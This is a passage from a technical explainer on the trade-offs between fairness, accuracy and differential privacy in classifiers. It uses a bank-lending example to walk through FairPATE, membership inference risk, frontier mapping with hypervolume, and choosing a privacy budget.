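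The builder chooses λ but learns the resulting disparity only after training. PUFFLE, a later method, adjusts λ during training to reach a chosen target. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, Yaghini and colleagues found that the penalty alone could produce very small disparities only by making the model useless.

### PATE and FairPATE

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) protects records by adding noise to models' votes rather than to gradients. The bank would split its customers' records into, say, 100 separate parts and train a model, called a teacher, on each part. The teachers then vote on whether to approve each applicant in a public dataset. The bank adds noise to the vote counts and uses the winning decision as the applicant's label. It then trains another model, called the student, on the labelled public data and releases only the student. Each customer's record is used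 to train only one teacher, so it can change only one vote per applicant.

A near-unanimous vote reveals very little, because changing one vote would hardly ever change the winner. PATE therefore first checks, with noise added, whether enough teachers agree, and leaves the applicant unlabelled if they do not. This check uses less of the privacy budget than producing a label does.

FairPATE adds a second reason to leave someone unlabelled. For an applicant from group z, it works as follows.

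1. Check that enough teachers agree, as in PATE.
2. Add noise to the votes and find the winning label, k.
3. If group z has had fewer than a minimum number of answers, accept the label, because the group's rates are still too uncertain.
4. Otherwise, work out what share of group z's answers would be k if this one counted, and subtract the share of k among everyone else's answers. Accept the label if the difference is below γ, and reject it if not.

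Suppose γ = 0.05 and the teachers have labelled 50 applicants from each group, approving 20 in the first and 18 in the second. The next applicant is from the first group, and the teachers vote to approve. That would raise the first group's approval rate to 21/51, or 0.412, compared with 0.36 in the second group. The difference of 0.052 exceeds γ, so FairPATE rejects the label. It would have accepted a vote to refuse the same applicant.

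Rejecting a label uses no more privacy budget than the noisy vote behind it. Yaghini and colleagues also say that FairPATE saves budget on these rejections because it never answers the query. That is hard to accept, since FairPATE must find the label that wins the noisy vote before it can decide whether to reject it, and a rejection reveals something about the result. If the accounting omits this privacy loss, the ε values reported for FairPATE at tight disparity targets may be too low.

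Applying the fairness rule to the teachers, or to the data they learn from, puts it before the private step, so it adds the kind of privacy loss described in Theorem 3.1. Applying it only to the student adds no privacy loss, but by then the bank has used privacy budget on labels that it goes on to discard.

In the main comparison, FairPATE and FairDP-SGD also filter the finished model's answers using a rule like step 4. The filter withholds any answer that would push the disparity above the target. The table gives results for UTKFace, where the task was to predict gender and groups were defined by race, and for ColorMNIST, a set of coloured digits grouped by colour. Coverage is the share of cases the model answered.

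| Dataset | Priority | Method | ε | Disparity | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Low disparity | FairPATE | 8.65 | 0.01 | 83.8% | 78% |
| UTKFace | Low disparity | FairDP-SGD | 8.0 | 0.01 | 81.2% | 72% |
| UTKFace | Small budget | FairPATE | 2.0 | 0.13 | 74.0% | 98% |
| UTKFace | Small budget | FairDP-SGD | 2.0 | 0.15 | 75.3% | 99% |
| UTKFace | Accuracy | FairPATE | 10.0 | 0.20 | 82.9% | 97% |
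| UTKFace | Accuracy | FairDP-SGD | 10.0 | 0.10 | 81.3% | 96% |
| ColorMNIST | Low disparity | FairPATE | 2.88 | 0.01 | 85.6% | 62% |
| ColorMNIST | Low disparity | FairDP-SGD | 1.0 | 0.01 | 85.4% | 64% |
| ColorMNIST | Small budget | FairPATE | 1.0 | 0.10 | 73.8% | 100% |
| ColorMNIST | Small budget | FairDP-SGD | 1.0 | 0.10 | 88.8% | 100% |
| ColorMNIST | Accuracy | FairPATE | 2.87 | 0.10 | 88.5% | 99% |
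| ColorMNIST | Accuracy | FairDP-SGD | 2.0 | 0.10 | 88.6% | 99% |

Neither method is better in every case. FairPATE did better on UTKFace at a low disparity, but FairDP-SGD was 15 points more accurate on ColorMNIST at ε = 1. That FairDP-SGD model also dominates both ColorMNIST models chosen for accuracy, so the search had not found the best available models.

Yaghini and colleagues also tried ordinary PATE with a balancing step for the student's data. At a disparity of 0.01, this method answered more cases than FairPATE on both datasets (82% on UTKFace and 69% on ColorMNIST), but it was less accurate by about one point on UTKFace and five on ColorMNIST.

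### Coverage as a hidden cost

On UTKFace, FairPATE was more accurate at a disparity of 0.01 than at 0.20, even with a slightly smaller privacy budget, but these accuracy figures must exclude the cases the model declined to answer. Otherwise, the low-disparity model could not have had an accuracy of 83.8% with a coverage of 78%. It answered about 65% of all cases correctly, compared with 80% for the model at 0.20. On ColorMNIST, the same calculation gives 53% for the low-disparity model and 88% for the other.

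A classifier that declines to answer some cases can meet a disparity target without helping anyone in the worse-off group. The bank's original classifier approved 480 of 800 applicants in the first group and 72 of 200 in the second. The bank could bring the disparity below 0.05 in two ways, both of which leave the second group with 72 loans. It could decline to answer 258 of the first-group applicants it would have approved. The approval rate among those who got an answer would then be 41% in the first group and 36% in the second. Or it could decline to answer 70 of the second-group applicants it would have refused, which would raise that group's rate to 55%, compared with 60% in the first.

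Whether the result is fair then depends on what happens to the applicants who get no answer from the model. If no answer means no loan, the first approach lowers the first group's real approval rate to 28%, and 258 people lose loans that most of them would have repaid. The second approach leaves the real disparity unchanged at 0.24. If these applicants go to a loan officer, the outcome depends on the officer's decisions, which the model's disparity figure does not include.

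A rule like FairPATE's declines both kinds of case, depending on who has applied so far. Two people with identical files could be treated differently because one applied an hour later. A builder who uses such a filter should therefore record coverage for each group and each predicted answer, and recalculate disparity with the declined cases included.

### When fairness corrections expose people's records

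Fairness methods can also affect how much a model reveals about the people in its training data. One way to measure this is membership inference, an attack that tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so the attacker checks whether the error on a record is below some threshold. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A successful attack can be harmful in itself, for example by revealing that someone has a criminal record if everyone in the data has one.

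Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared models trained with and without an equalized odds requirement, none of them differentially private. They split people into four subgroups by group and true outcome, and gave the attacker the best threshold for each. On 2,500 artificial records, the requirement raised the attack's success on the smallest subgroup from 60.7% to 68.3% and barely changed it for the others.

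This happened because the model had so few training examples from that subgroup that it met the fairness requirement largely by memorizing them. The requirement raised its accuracy on those examples from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on new people from the subgroup rose only from 42% to 54%.

The largest increase in the main tests on real data came from decision trees trained on law school records, where the attack's success rate on white students with the unfavourable outcome rose from 71.1% to 81.8%. These students made up 2.7% of the data, and the ordinary model almost always misclassified them. For non-white students with the same outcome, the rate rose only from 72.6% to 74.5%. The added risk therefore fell on people whose outcomes were hard for the model to predict, who are not always the people a fairness policy is meant to protect.

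Correcting the model after training had the opposite effect. In the artificial data, it lowered the attack's success on the most exposed subgroup from 63.9% to 55%, but only by making the model much worse for a better-served subgroup, whose training accuracy fell from 86% to 48%. The drop in attack success is therefore a poor reason to correct after training.

Later studies found that the effect depends on the model. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025), Tian, Zhang and colleagues tested five fairness methods applied during training, using more than 400 neural networks and three sets of face photographs. Existing privacy attacks worked less well on the fairer models, which were less confident about most of their training data. However, an attacker who could compare a fairer model's answers with those of the original model did much better. A builder should therefore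 avoid releasing both versions unless the privacy accounting covers both together.

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* ran three attacks on each subgroup separately. It tested five fairness methods on ten versions of common datasets and averaged the results over 20 runs. The smallest subgroups were consistently the most exposed, but no fairness method raised or lowered the risk in every case. The kind of training requirement Chang and Shokri used reduced the risk in random forests but did badly in decision trees and neural networks. Overall accuracy stayed within three points of the original, while accuracy for individual subgroups rose or fell by as much as 33 points.

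Adding differential privacy brought the attacks close to guessing for nearly every subgroup, but some subgroups lost a lot of accuracy. In a bank marketing dataset, private random forests with no fairness method lost 40 and 35 points of accuracy on the two subgroups with the favourable outcome, while accuracy on the other two rose slightly. This looks like the familiar failure in which a model gives almost everyone the most common answer. In the Compas data at ε = 5, the smallest subgroup's risk stayed noticeably above guessing with all five fairness methods, and its accuracy fell by as much as 49 points.

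Differential privacy puts the same limit on everyone's risk, but actual risks below that limit can differ. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* measured these differences by training 400 models, with each record randomly included or left out, and giving the attacker a separate threshold for each record. Its measure of risk is 0 for guessing and 100 for an attack that always succeeds. The table shows the gap between the most and least exposed digits on MNIST, including under DP-SGD-S, which is meant to narrow it.

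| Training method | ε | Accuracy | Gap in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no limit | 95.9% | 4.92 |
| DP-SGD | 10 | 94.5% | 3.54 |
| DP-SGD-S | 10 | 92.6% | 2.92 |
| DP-SGD | 1 | 89.1% | 1.83 |
| DP-SGD-S | 1 | 88.6% | 1.55 |

These gaps are modest, and on the Adult income data the gap was under half a point even without private training. The measured gap also depends on the type of attack. With an attack that uses one threshold per group, as in Chang and Shokri's work, the MNIST gap appeared to be 1.25 points both with and without DP-SGD at ε = 10, which would have hidden the benefit of private training.

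DP-SGD-S clips more heavily the groups that contribute most to the gradient, because the model memorizes their records most. The earlier method with separate clipping bounds did the reverse to even out accuracy. A builder who sets clipping bounds by group may therefore have to choose between equal accuracy and equal privacy protection.

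## Mapping the frontier for a given model and dataset

Once the bank has chosen a training method, it needs to know which combinations of accuracy, disparity and privacy budget that method can reach on the bank's data. Watson notes that there is still no complete theory of which combinations are achievable, so the bank has to train many models and record the combination each one achieves.

1. Choose ranges. Space the privacy budgets by ratio, for example ε = 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and take penalty weights from zero up to a value that clearly damages accuracy. Vary the clipping bound, learning rate, batch size and training length too.
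2. Train a model at each combination of settings, or at a sample of them, using several random seeds.
3. Record the accuracy, disparity and ε that each model achieved, and average the results over the seeds.
4. Discard the dominated models, but keep any that lost by less than the spread between seeds.
5. Retrain the remaining models with new seeds, and measure them on data that played no part in choosing them.

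The achieved values matter because they often differ from the requested ones. If the bank requests a disparity of 0.05 but the model's disparity on new applicants is 0.08, the model should be plotted at 0.08. The achieved ε can also be lower than the budget, since training stops before exceeding it. Yaghini and colleagues therefore report only achieved values. If a model can decline cases, the map must include coverage as a fourth quantity. Otherwise, a model that answers 62% of cases could appear to dominate one that answers them all.

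Trying every combination of settings quickly becomes impractical. Five values for each of six settings would take 15,625 training runs, before any repeats. Every run on real records also uses privacy budget that the ε of a single model does not include.

### Hypervolume

A guided search uses the results so far to decide which model to train next, so it needs a way to score a whole set of models. The usual score is hypervolume, the size of the region that the models dominate.

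This example uses models 1 and 2 from the bank's earlier list and leaves privacy out for now. Model 1 has 87% accuracy and a disparity of 0.24, and model 2 has 84% and 0.06. The bank picks a reference point that is worse than both, say 70% accuracy and a disparity of 0.30. Each model forms a rectangle with that point. In percentage points, model 1's rectangle is 17 by 6, with an area of 102, and model 2's is 14 by 24, with an area of 336. The rectangles overlap in an area of 14 by 6, or 84, so the hypervolume, which is the total area they cover, is 102 + 336 − 84 = 354.

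A new model with 82% accuracy and a disparity of 0.02 would add a strip of 12 by 4 and raise the total to 402. If its disparity were 0.10 instead, it would add nothing, because model 2 would dominate it. With privacy as a third quantity, the rectangles become boxes.

### How PFairDP searches

*Automated discovery of trade-off between utility, privacy and fairness* (Ficiu, Lawrence and Paleyes, 2023) introduces PFairDP, a guided search that varies six settings: the noise level, the clipping bound, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data, and a repair level between 0 and 1. A step before training makes the two groups' data overlap, and the repair level controls how much.

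1. Train 16 models with random settings and record the accuracy, disparity and ε of each.
2. Fit a surrogate model, which predicts these three values for settings that the search has not tried. PFairDP uses Gaussian processes, which also estimate how uncertain each prediction is.
3. For each candidate setting, calculate the expected hypervolume improvement. This is the average amount that the new model would add to the hypervolume, given the range of results the surrogate predicts.
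4. Train a model at the setting with the largest expected improvement, add its results to the data and return to step 2.

In the bank's example, a setting with an even chance of adding 48 or nothing has an expected improvement of 24, so the search would try it before a setting certain to add 10. This is why the search explores uncertain settings as well as ones close to its best results.

The reference point also affects the search. Ficiu and colleagues set it at zero accuracy, a disparity of 1 and ε = 1, so a model with ε above 1 adds nothing to the hypervolume. A bank willing to accept ε = 8 would need a reference point with a higher ε. PFairDP puts ε on a logarithmic scale, so reducing it from 0.4 to 0.2 counts as much as reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1.

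Ficiu and colleagues tested the search on Adult and on MEPS, a US health survey, where the task was to predict who would need medical care at least ten times. They did 250 guided runs after the 16 random ones, and compared them with 256 runs of grid search and 300 of random search. Random search beat grid search, but the guided search reached the largest hypervolume on both datasets and was already ahead after about 100 runs.

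The comparison somewhat favours the guided search, which picks each run to increase the same quantity used to compare the methods. The grid was also at a disadvantage, because it tried only four values for each of four settings and kept the learning rate and batch size fixed. Guided runs have to happen largely one after another, whereas random ones can all run at once, so a bank with many machines and little time might do better with random search.

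### Choosing between neighbouring models

Ficiu and colleagues list pairs of models with similar accuracy from each search.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ε | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.75% | 0.39 | 0.0515 |
| Adult | 80.50% | 0.06 | 0.0552 |
| MEPS | 84.46% | 0.44 | 0.0161 |
| MEPS | 84.72% | 0.25 | 0.0178 |

On the Adult dataset, accepting accuracy a quarter of a point lower and disparity 0.004 higher makes ε six times smaller. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, but a builder with a strict disparity cutoff of 0.05 would reject both models without ever seeing it.

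The differences in accuracy and disparity may be due to sampling error. The test set has 9,769 people, including about 3,100 women. If a model predicts a high income for about one person in ten, the standard error of its disparity is about 0.0065, so both models are within one standard error of the cutoff. The more accurate model classifies only about 24 more people correctly than the other.

The ε values have no sampling error because they are calculated, but they may understate the privacy loss of both models if the accounting leaves out the repair step. That step uses the real records before private training begins, and PFairDP adds noise only during training.

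### A replication that failed

Ficiu and colleagues also used PFairDP to repeat the four-network experiment on Adult from *Investigating Trade-offs in Utility, Fairness and Differential Privacy in Neural Networks* (Pannekoek and Spigler, 2021). They used the same network design, data preparation and privacy budget (ε = 0.1).

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rerun | Disparity, original | Disparity, rerun |
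|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.14% | 85.03% | 0.131 | 0.180 |
| Private only | 84.03% | 82.58% | 0.136 | 0.139 |
| Fair only | 79.25% | 78.48% | 0.057 | 0.029 |
| Private and fair | 82.98% | 74.16% | 0.048 | 0.027 |

The private and fair network lost almost nine points of accuracy in the rerun, falling to 74.16%. That is worse than predicting a low income for everyone, which is right 75.4% of the time, so the network's small disparity is no evidence of fairness. It dominated the fair-only network in the original, but in the rerun it was four points less accurate than that network and had almost the same disparity.

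Ficiu and colleagues point out that their result agrees with other studies in which private training lowers accuracy. The original study, by Pannekoek and Spigler, is also odd because the private network's accuracy stayed at about 84% for every budget from ε = 0.1 to ε = 100, although the smallest budget needs far more noise than the largest. Either the task tolerates noise unusually well or the noise did not work as intended.

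The rerun is not necessarily right either. Even before privacy or fairness was added, the two sets of software produced networks with quite different disparities. The fairness step changes decisions close to the cut-off, and its default settings may have suited one network's scores better than the other's.

Repeating the original with more seeds would not have revealed the problem. Pannekoek and Spigler ran each network ten times, and the accuracy of the private and fair network had a standard deviation of 0.19 points. That measures randomness within one piece of software, and the gap between the two pieces of software was over 40 times as large. A single published curve can therefore help a builder decide which settings to try, but it can't guarantee a result. Before relying on one, the builder should reproduce its plain model and at least one model that combines both protections.

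### Reading one slice of the frontier

A three-dimensional frontier is hard to read from a printed plot. It is easier to fix one quantity and see how the other two change.

Yaghini and colleagues map the frontier for FairPATE on UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs. At ε = 3, with a disparity limit of 0.05, the model can answer 84% of cases. Loosening the limit to 0.10 raises coverage to 89% and accuracy by 1.5%. Accuracy counts only the answered cases, so the share of all cases answered correctly rises by more than either gain alone. If accuracy rose from 80% to 81.5%, for example, that share would rise from 67% to 73%.

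Whether that is worth twice the disparity is a social question, and Yaghini and colleagues want officials or the public, rather than engineers, to decide it. The figures apply only to this part of the frontier. At another budget, the same change in disparity could increase coverage much more or hardly at all.

### Borrowing a frontier from another dataset

A regulator that wants to set limits for lenders usually cannot train models on the lenders' customer records. Yaghini and colleagues suggest that the regulator could map the frontier on a similar dataset it has.

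Their evidence comes from comparing UTKFace with FairFace, another set of face photographs. The task in both was to predict gender, with groups defined by race. FairFace has about four times as many images and seven racial groups instead of five. Accuracy differed between the two, but the frontiers had very similar shapes. The frontiers for predicting smiles in CelebA and disease in the CheXpert X-rays followed the same general trends but had different shapes.

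This supports only a limited use of borrowed frontiers, because it is one matching pair, judged by eye, and both models used the same training method and the same type of pretrained network. A regulator could use a similar shape to estimate roughly where tightening the disparity limit starts to reduce accuracy sharply, but not to predict what accuracy a lender will reach. If a disparity of 0.05 allows 84% accuracy on the public data and 76% on the lender's, a rule requiring 80% accuracy at that disparity could easily be met on the public data but not on the lender's.

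Yaghini and colleagues say that the two tasks must be close enough, but the regulator cannot check this without results from the private data. It could ask each lender to train at three or four specified settings and report the achieved values. If the reported values fell along the borrowed curve, the regulator would have some reason to trust the rest of it.

Builders can also use a frontier mapped on other data. A bank that first tests settings on public data can rule out poor ones without using any of its customers' privacy budget.

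### Why the true frontier may be further out

An estimated frontier includes only trained models, so a better training method can shift it substantially. Ficiu and colleagues compared PFairDP with an earlier private logistic regression by Xu, Yuan and Wu on the Adult dataset. At ε = 0.1, the earlier method had an accuracy of 62.6% and a disparity of 0.088, while PFairDP had 78.5% and 0.027. The comparison is not quite equal, because the earlier method met the stricter guarantee of δ = 0. Still, anyone who had taken the earlier results as the frontier would have greatly overestimated how much accuracy and fairness must be given up for privacy.

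Calculating a limit that no model can beat can help show how much improvement is still possible. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) derives such a limit for decision quality and fairness from each person's chance of a good outcome, given their features and group. If the limit at a disparity of 0.06 were 88% accuracy and the bank's best model had 84%, a better model could add at most four percentage points. The limit is only as accurate as the estimated chances, and it ignores privacy, so a private model may never get close to it.

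Limited data also keep models away from the true frontier. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) analysed linear models that serve two groups, without privacy protection. They proved that the gap to the frontier shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Even when limited data barely change the overall loss, they can raise one group's error and lower the other's, which gives the bank a different balance from the one it chose.

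### Why the chosen models look too good

Measurement error pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose 20 models all have a true disparity of 0.08, and the bank measures each with an independent standard error of 0.02. The lowest reading will be about 0.04 on average, so the bank would believe it had met a target of 0.05 when none of its models had. The error in the lowest reading would grow as the bank trained more models.

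In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) measured how the frontier changed between validation and test records, using a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, with precision and recall as the two goals. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, chose the best on 200 validation records and measured those on 200 test records. Some models on the validation frontier were dominated on the test records, so the researchers calculated an optimistic hypervolume from the chosen models that still did best and a pessimistic one from those that did worst.

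| Random forests tried | Validation | Test, optimistic | Test, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

Going from 200 to 500 models improved the validation score, but the result of an unlucky choice from the frontier got worse. This finding comes from one small dataset, which Feurer and colleagues picked partly because its results vary so much. A small group in a larger dataset can cause the same problem, because its approval rate is calculated from few people.

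The remedy is to choose the frontier on validation data and report every chosen model's test results, including those of models that turn out to be dominated. Published work often skips this. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) picks its frontiers from the test results of all the models in a run, so they probably look better than the results a user would get after choosing a model. Ficiu and colleagues list only a training set and a test set for each dataset, so PFairDP may have the same problem.

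Guided searches also make error margins harder to calculate. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) explains that if the builder fixes a grid of penalty weights in advance, adding the chances of error at each point gives an upper limit on the chance of error anywhere on the grid. This doesn't work directly if each new weight depends on the last measured disparity. One compromise is to search freely first, then retrain at a short, fixed list of settings.

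A lender can't be certain how accurate its algorithm is, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu (2026) gives methods for testing whether an existing algorithm could be on the accuracy-fairness frontier despite the missing outcomes. If the data rule this out, Liu can, for some measures of error, construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

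### Comparing two frontiers

Hypervolume is the usual measure for comparing the frontiers of two training methods, but the result depends on the reference point. With the reference at 70% accuracy and a disparity of 0.30, model 1 alone covers an area of 102, and model 4, with 80% accuracy and a disparity of 0.06, covers 240. Moving the reference to 78% accuracy reduces these areas to 54 and 48, so model 1 now has the larger area.

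Recent papers choose the reference point for hypervolume in different ways. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* uses the worst possible value of each measure. *FairRF* (2026) uses the worst values among the compared methods plus a margin, so one very poor method can change the scores of all the others. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) picks a point that favours fairness, on the grounds that fairness is harder to improve. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* reports results for two reference points and calculates the hypervolume separately for each seed, which makes it easier to see whether one method's advantage over another is reliable.

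Other scores measure how many options a frontier contains and how well they are spread out. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs*, plot five scores, including hypervolume, on a radar chart and compare the areas. Chart area and hypervolume can rank systems differently. On a set of 3,300 eye scans, one system had a larger hypervolume than the other (0.76 against 0.73) but a smaller chart area (0.28 against 0.35).

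In one simulation by Özbulak and colleagues, a system with a single model had a hypervolume of 0.24, and a system with eight good models had 0.09. The eight-model system scored better on chart area, and the researchers judged it better overall. Yet none of its models can dominate the single model, because any model that did would have a hypervolume of at least 0.24 by itself. The chart area also changes with the order of the five scores. Chart area is a poor guide for a bank that will use only one model.

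*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) adds a more practical measure, the fairness gain, which compares two frontiers at the same level of performance. The bank could fix ε and the lowest accuracy it would accept, then compare the disparity each method reaches at those levels on test data. If the difference is smaller than the spread between random seeds, the bank has no good reason to prefer either method.

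## Choosing the privacy budget

After mapping the frontier, the bank has models with different privacy budgets, but it can't choose between ε = 1 and ε = 5 without knowing what each would mean for a customer. One way to find out is to calculate how much more certain each model could make an attacker who already suspects something about that customer.

### What ε lets an attacker learn

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a probability p that someone's record is in the training data. Ignoring δ, differential privacy lets the attacker's odds grow by a factor of at most e^ε, so after studying the model their certainty can be no higher than

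$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}p}{1-p+e^{\varepsilon}p}$$

For an attacker who starts at even odds, this is e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

With a bank, though, the attacker may already know that the person was a customer and want to know whether they defaulted. Changing a repayment to a default amounts to removing one record and adding another, so the limit is looser, and the attacker's odds can grow by a factor of up to e^{2ε}.

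| ε | In the data? (starting at 50%) | In the data? (starting at 10%) | Did this customer default? (starting at 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 69.1% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% | over 99.9% |

The limit also applies to attackers who try to identify many people in the data at once. If an attacker wrongly flags only 1% of the people who are not in the data, then at ε = 1 they can correctly flag at most 2.7% of the people who are. This maximum rises to 20% at ε = 3 and 99.3% at ε = 5, where the limit gives almost no protection.

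Differential privacy does not prevent an attacker from inferring things about a person that could be worked out without that person's record, as Near and Darais (2023) stress in a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. For example, if the model shows that people with large debts usually default, the attacker can infer that anyone with large debts will probably default, whether or not that person's record was in the training data.

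The figures in the table are worst cases. They assume that the attacker knows every other record and sees everything the training procedure produces, and that the person's record is as revealing as possible. Someone who sees only the bank's decisions knows far less. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, attacks on private models mostly did little better than guessing. But those results don't rule out better attacks that somebody may invent later, which the formal limit also covers.

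A large ε can also be less alarming when the attacker has many possibilities to choose from. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) gives the example of a survey that randomly changes some answers. For a yes-or-no question, 75% of the recorded answers are true at ε = 1.1. For a question about a person's favourite among 3,790 emoji, the share of true answers reaches 75% only at ε = 9.3. This gives the bank little reason to accept a large ε, because whether someone defaulted is a yes-or-no question.

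Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, start from an acceptable risk and work back to a value of ε. The data holder first decides how much a release may increase an attacker's odds of learning something sensitive because a person took part. This limit can depend on what the attacker believed beforehand. In their example, the odds may at most double if the attacker thought participants and non-participants equally likely to have the sensitive trait. They may grow tenfold if the attacker thought participants much less likely to have it, because the result would still not single participants out.

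The data holder then uses the smallest ε that any of these limits requires. In the example, doubling is the strictest limit. Setting e^{2ε} = 2 gives ε ≈ 0.35, far below the budgets in most machine learning research. Somebody still has to decide whether doubling is acceptable, but a bank's managers or customers can discuss that more easily than ε.

### Why there is no standard value

Researchers studying this trade-off have used very different privacy budgets. Ficiu and colleagues counted only models with ε below 1 towards their hypervolume. Yaghini and colleagues used values up to about 3 on ColorMNIST, Demelius and colleagues used 5 in their main tests, and Berrada and colleagues used 8 for X-rays. Ficiu and colleagues say there is no agreed threshold below which an algorithm counts as private.

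Larger values are used partly because accuracy can fall sharply without them. Cyffers reports that the best ordinary models reach about 90% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, while a fully private one reached 39.2% even at ε = 8.

Experts also disagree about the privacy budget. In interviews for *We Need a Standard* (2025), the values they described as common ranged from 0.001 to 20. Five considered a budget of 4 or lower to be common or ideal. One said that anything "above 10 is basically no privacy", while another would accept up to 20 for data with many variables.

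The main official guidance in the United States is a set of guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in final form in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). In the 2023 draft, Near and Darais called ε ≤ 1 a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. They noted that many real systems used values up to 20, and that values near 20 did not always protect people in experiments. When the final version came out, co-author Gary Howarth told NIST, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness."

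Published privacy budgets show how much privacy loss organisations have been willing to accept. These examples come from *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, which the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines keeps on his blog.

| Use | ε | What the budget protects |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, statistics on US broadband coverage | 0.2 | one user |
| Wikimedia, page views since February 2023 | 0.72 | one user's activity in a day |
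| LinkedIn, estimating users' race and ethnicity to measure bias | 4.5 | one user |
| Israel's Ministry of Health, synthetic birth records | 9.98 | one birth |
| Apple, discovering new words that people type | 16 | one user's data for a day |
| LinkedIn, audience statistics for marketers | 34.9 | one user, per analyst per month |

Most of these are statistics. Among trained models, the next-word predictors for Google's Gboard keyboard have privacy budgets from 0.69 to 10.61, depending on the language. Microsoft's standard policy for private machine learning appears to be ε = 4 for each user's data over six months.

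A bank should not treat these numbers as precedents, because organisations choose what to disclose. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that privacy budgets vary more in industry than in academic research, and that companies often disclose too little about them. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced a public register meant to help with this. NIST proposed to host it, but according to OpenDP, the paper on how it would run was still under revision in March 2026.

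### What the number covers

Two systems with the same ε can give very different protection. Cyffers argues that what a budget covers matters more than its exact value, and that researchers under pressure to report a small ε often get one by protecting less.

The biggest difference between privacy budgets is usually whether they cover one record or all of a person's records. Near and Darais give the example of a customer who bought 610 of the 632 spiced lattes that a shop sold in a month. If the budget covers one purchase, it hides whether the customer bought 610 or 611, but an attacker might still discover that they bought hundreds. A bank can protect the whole customer by keeping at most three loans per person in the data, for example, and adding enough noise to hide all three.

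Privacy budgets also add up over time. Desfontaines compares a budget of ε = 0.2 per user per day with one of ε = 3 per user per month. The daily budget protects a single day better, but over 30 days it adds up to ε = 6. If a bank retrains its model every quarter at ε = 1, the yearly total can reach ε = 4 for each customer whose record stays in the data.

The budget may also cover only part of a record. *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, by Jagielski and colleagues, protects only the sensitive attribute, so its ε does not cover a person's income, debts or repayment history. Cyffers objects to the similar practice of treating only the outcome as private, because other information that predicts the outcome well is also sensitive. A postcode that predicts race is sensitive for the same reason.

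Who adds the noise also matters. If several banks train a model together, a central server they trust can add noise to their combined results, or each bank can add its own before sending anything. Cyffers points out that if n participants add equal Gaussian noise, a budget of ε for what each one sends corresponds to roughly ε/√n for the combined result. With 10,000 participants, the same computation has a budget of 8 for what each one sends and roughly 0.08 for the combined result. The smaller number applies only if the participants trust the server.

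Finally, ε depends on δ. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, a common way of accounting for noise, uses a single number, ρ. Near and Darais show that ρ = 0.1 corresponds to ε = 1.45 if δ is 0.01, and to ε = 4.39 if δ is 10⁻²⁰. *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls a single pair of values an incomplete and potentially misleading report. A bank that has to publish ε should also publish the noise level and number of training rounds, so that others can recalculate ε.

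### What uses up the budget

The budget has to cover every calculation that uses customers' records and affects what the bank releases, including the training run, the search for good settings and any measurement of disparity. The budgets for these calculations add up, so ten calculations at ε = 0.1 use at most 1 in total. PUFFLE divides its budget into three parts for this reason.

Hyperparameter search can reveal information about the training data, but people often leave it out of the privacy budget because a learning rate seems unlikely to reveal anyone's data. Papernot and Steinke demonstrated the leak by tuning one setting of a simple classifier on 40 artificial records, then adding eight unusual ones and tuning it again. The best value changed so much that anyone who saw it could tell whether the unusual records were there. Tuning without privacy and then training privately with the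 chosen settings therefore leaks information that the reported ε doesn't account for.

Every run in the search uses some of the privacy budget, even if the bank releases only one model. Suppose it trains m models, each at budget ε, and releases the best. The released model will be poor only if every run went badly. If one customer's record can make a bad run e^ε times more likely, it can make m bad runs e^{mε} times more likely. The total budget can therefore reach mε in the worst case, as Papernot and Steinke show. Demelius and colleagues tried up to 384 private settings at ε = 5, which would add up to 1,920. With more careful accounting for DP-SGD, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs, but it is still far too large.

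The solution is to make the number of runs random. A poor result is then weaker evidence about the data, because the search may have stopped after one or two runs. For δ = 0, Liu and Talwar proved that drawing the number from a geometric distribution limits the total privacy loss to 3ε, however many runs the bank expects to do. Papernot and Steinke reduced this to 2ε with a logarithmic distribution and extended the approach to DP-SGD.

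These results come with conditions that matter for mapping a frontier.

- The bank must choose the distribution in advance and pick each run's settings at random. A guided search like PFairDP does not qualify.
- The bank can release only the best model. If it publishes the whole frontier, it must count every model on it.
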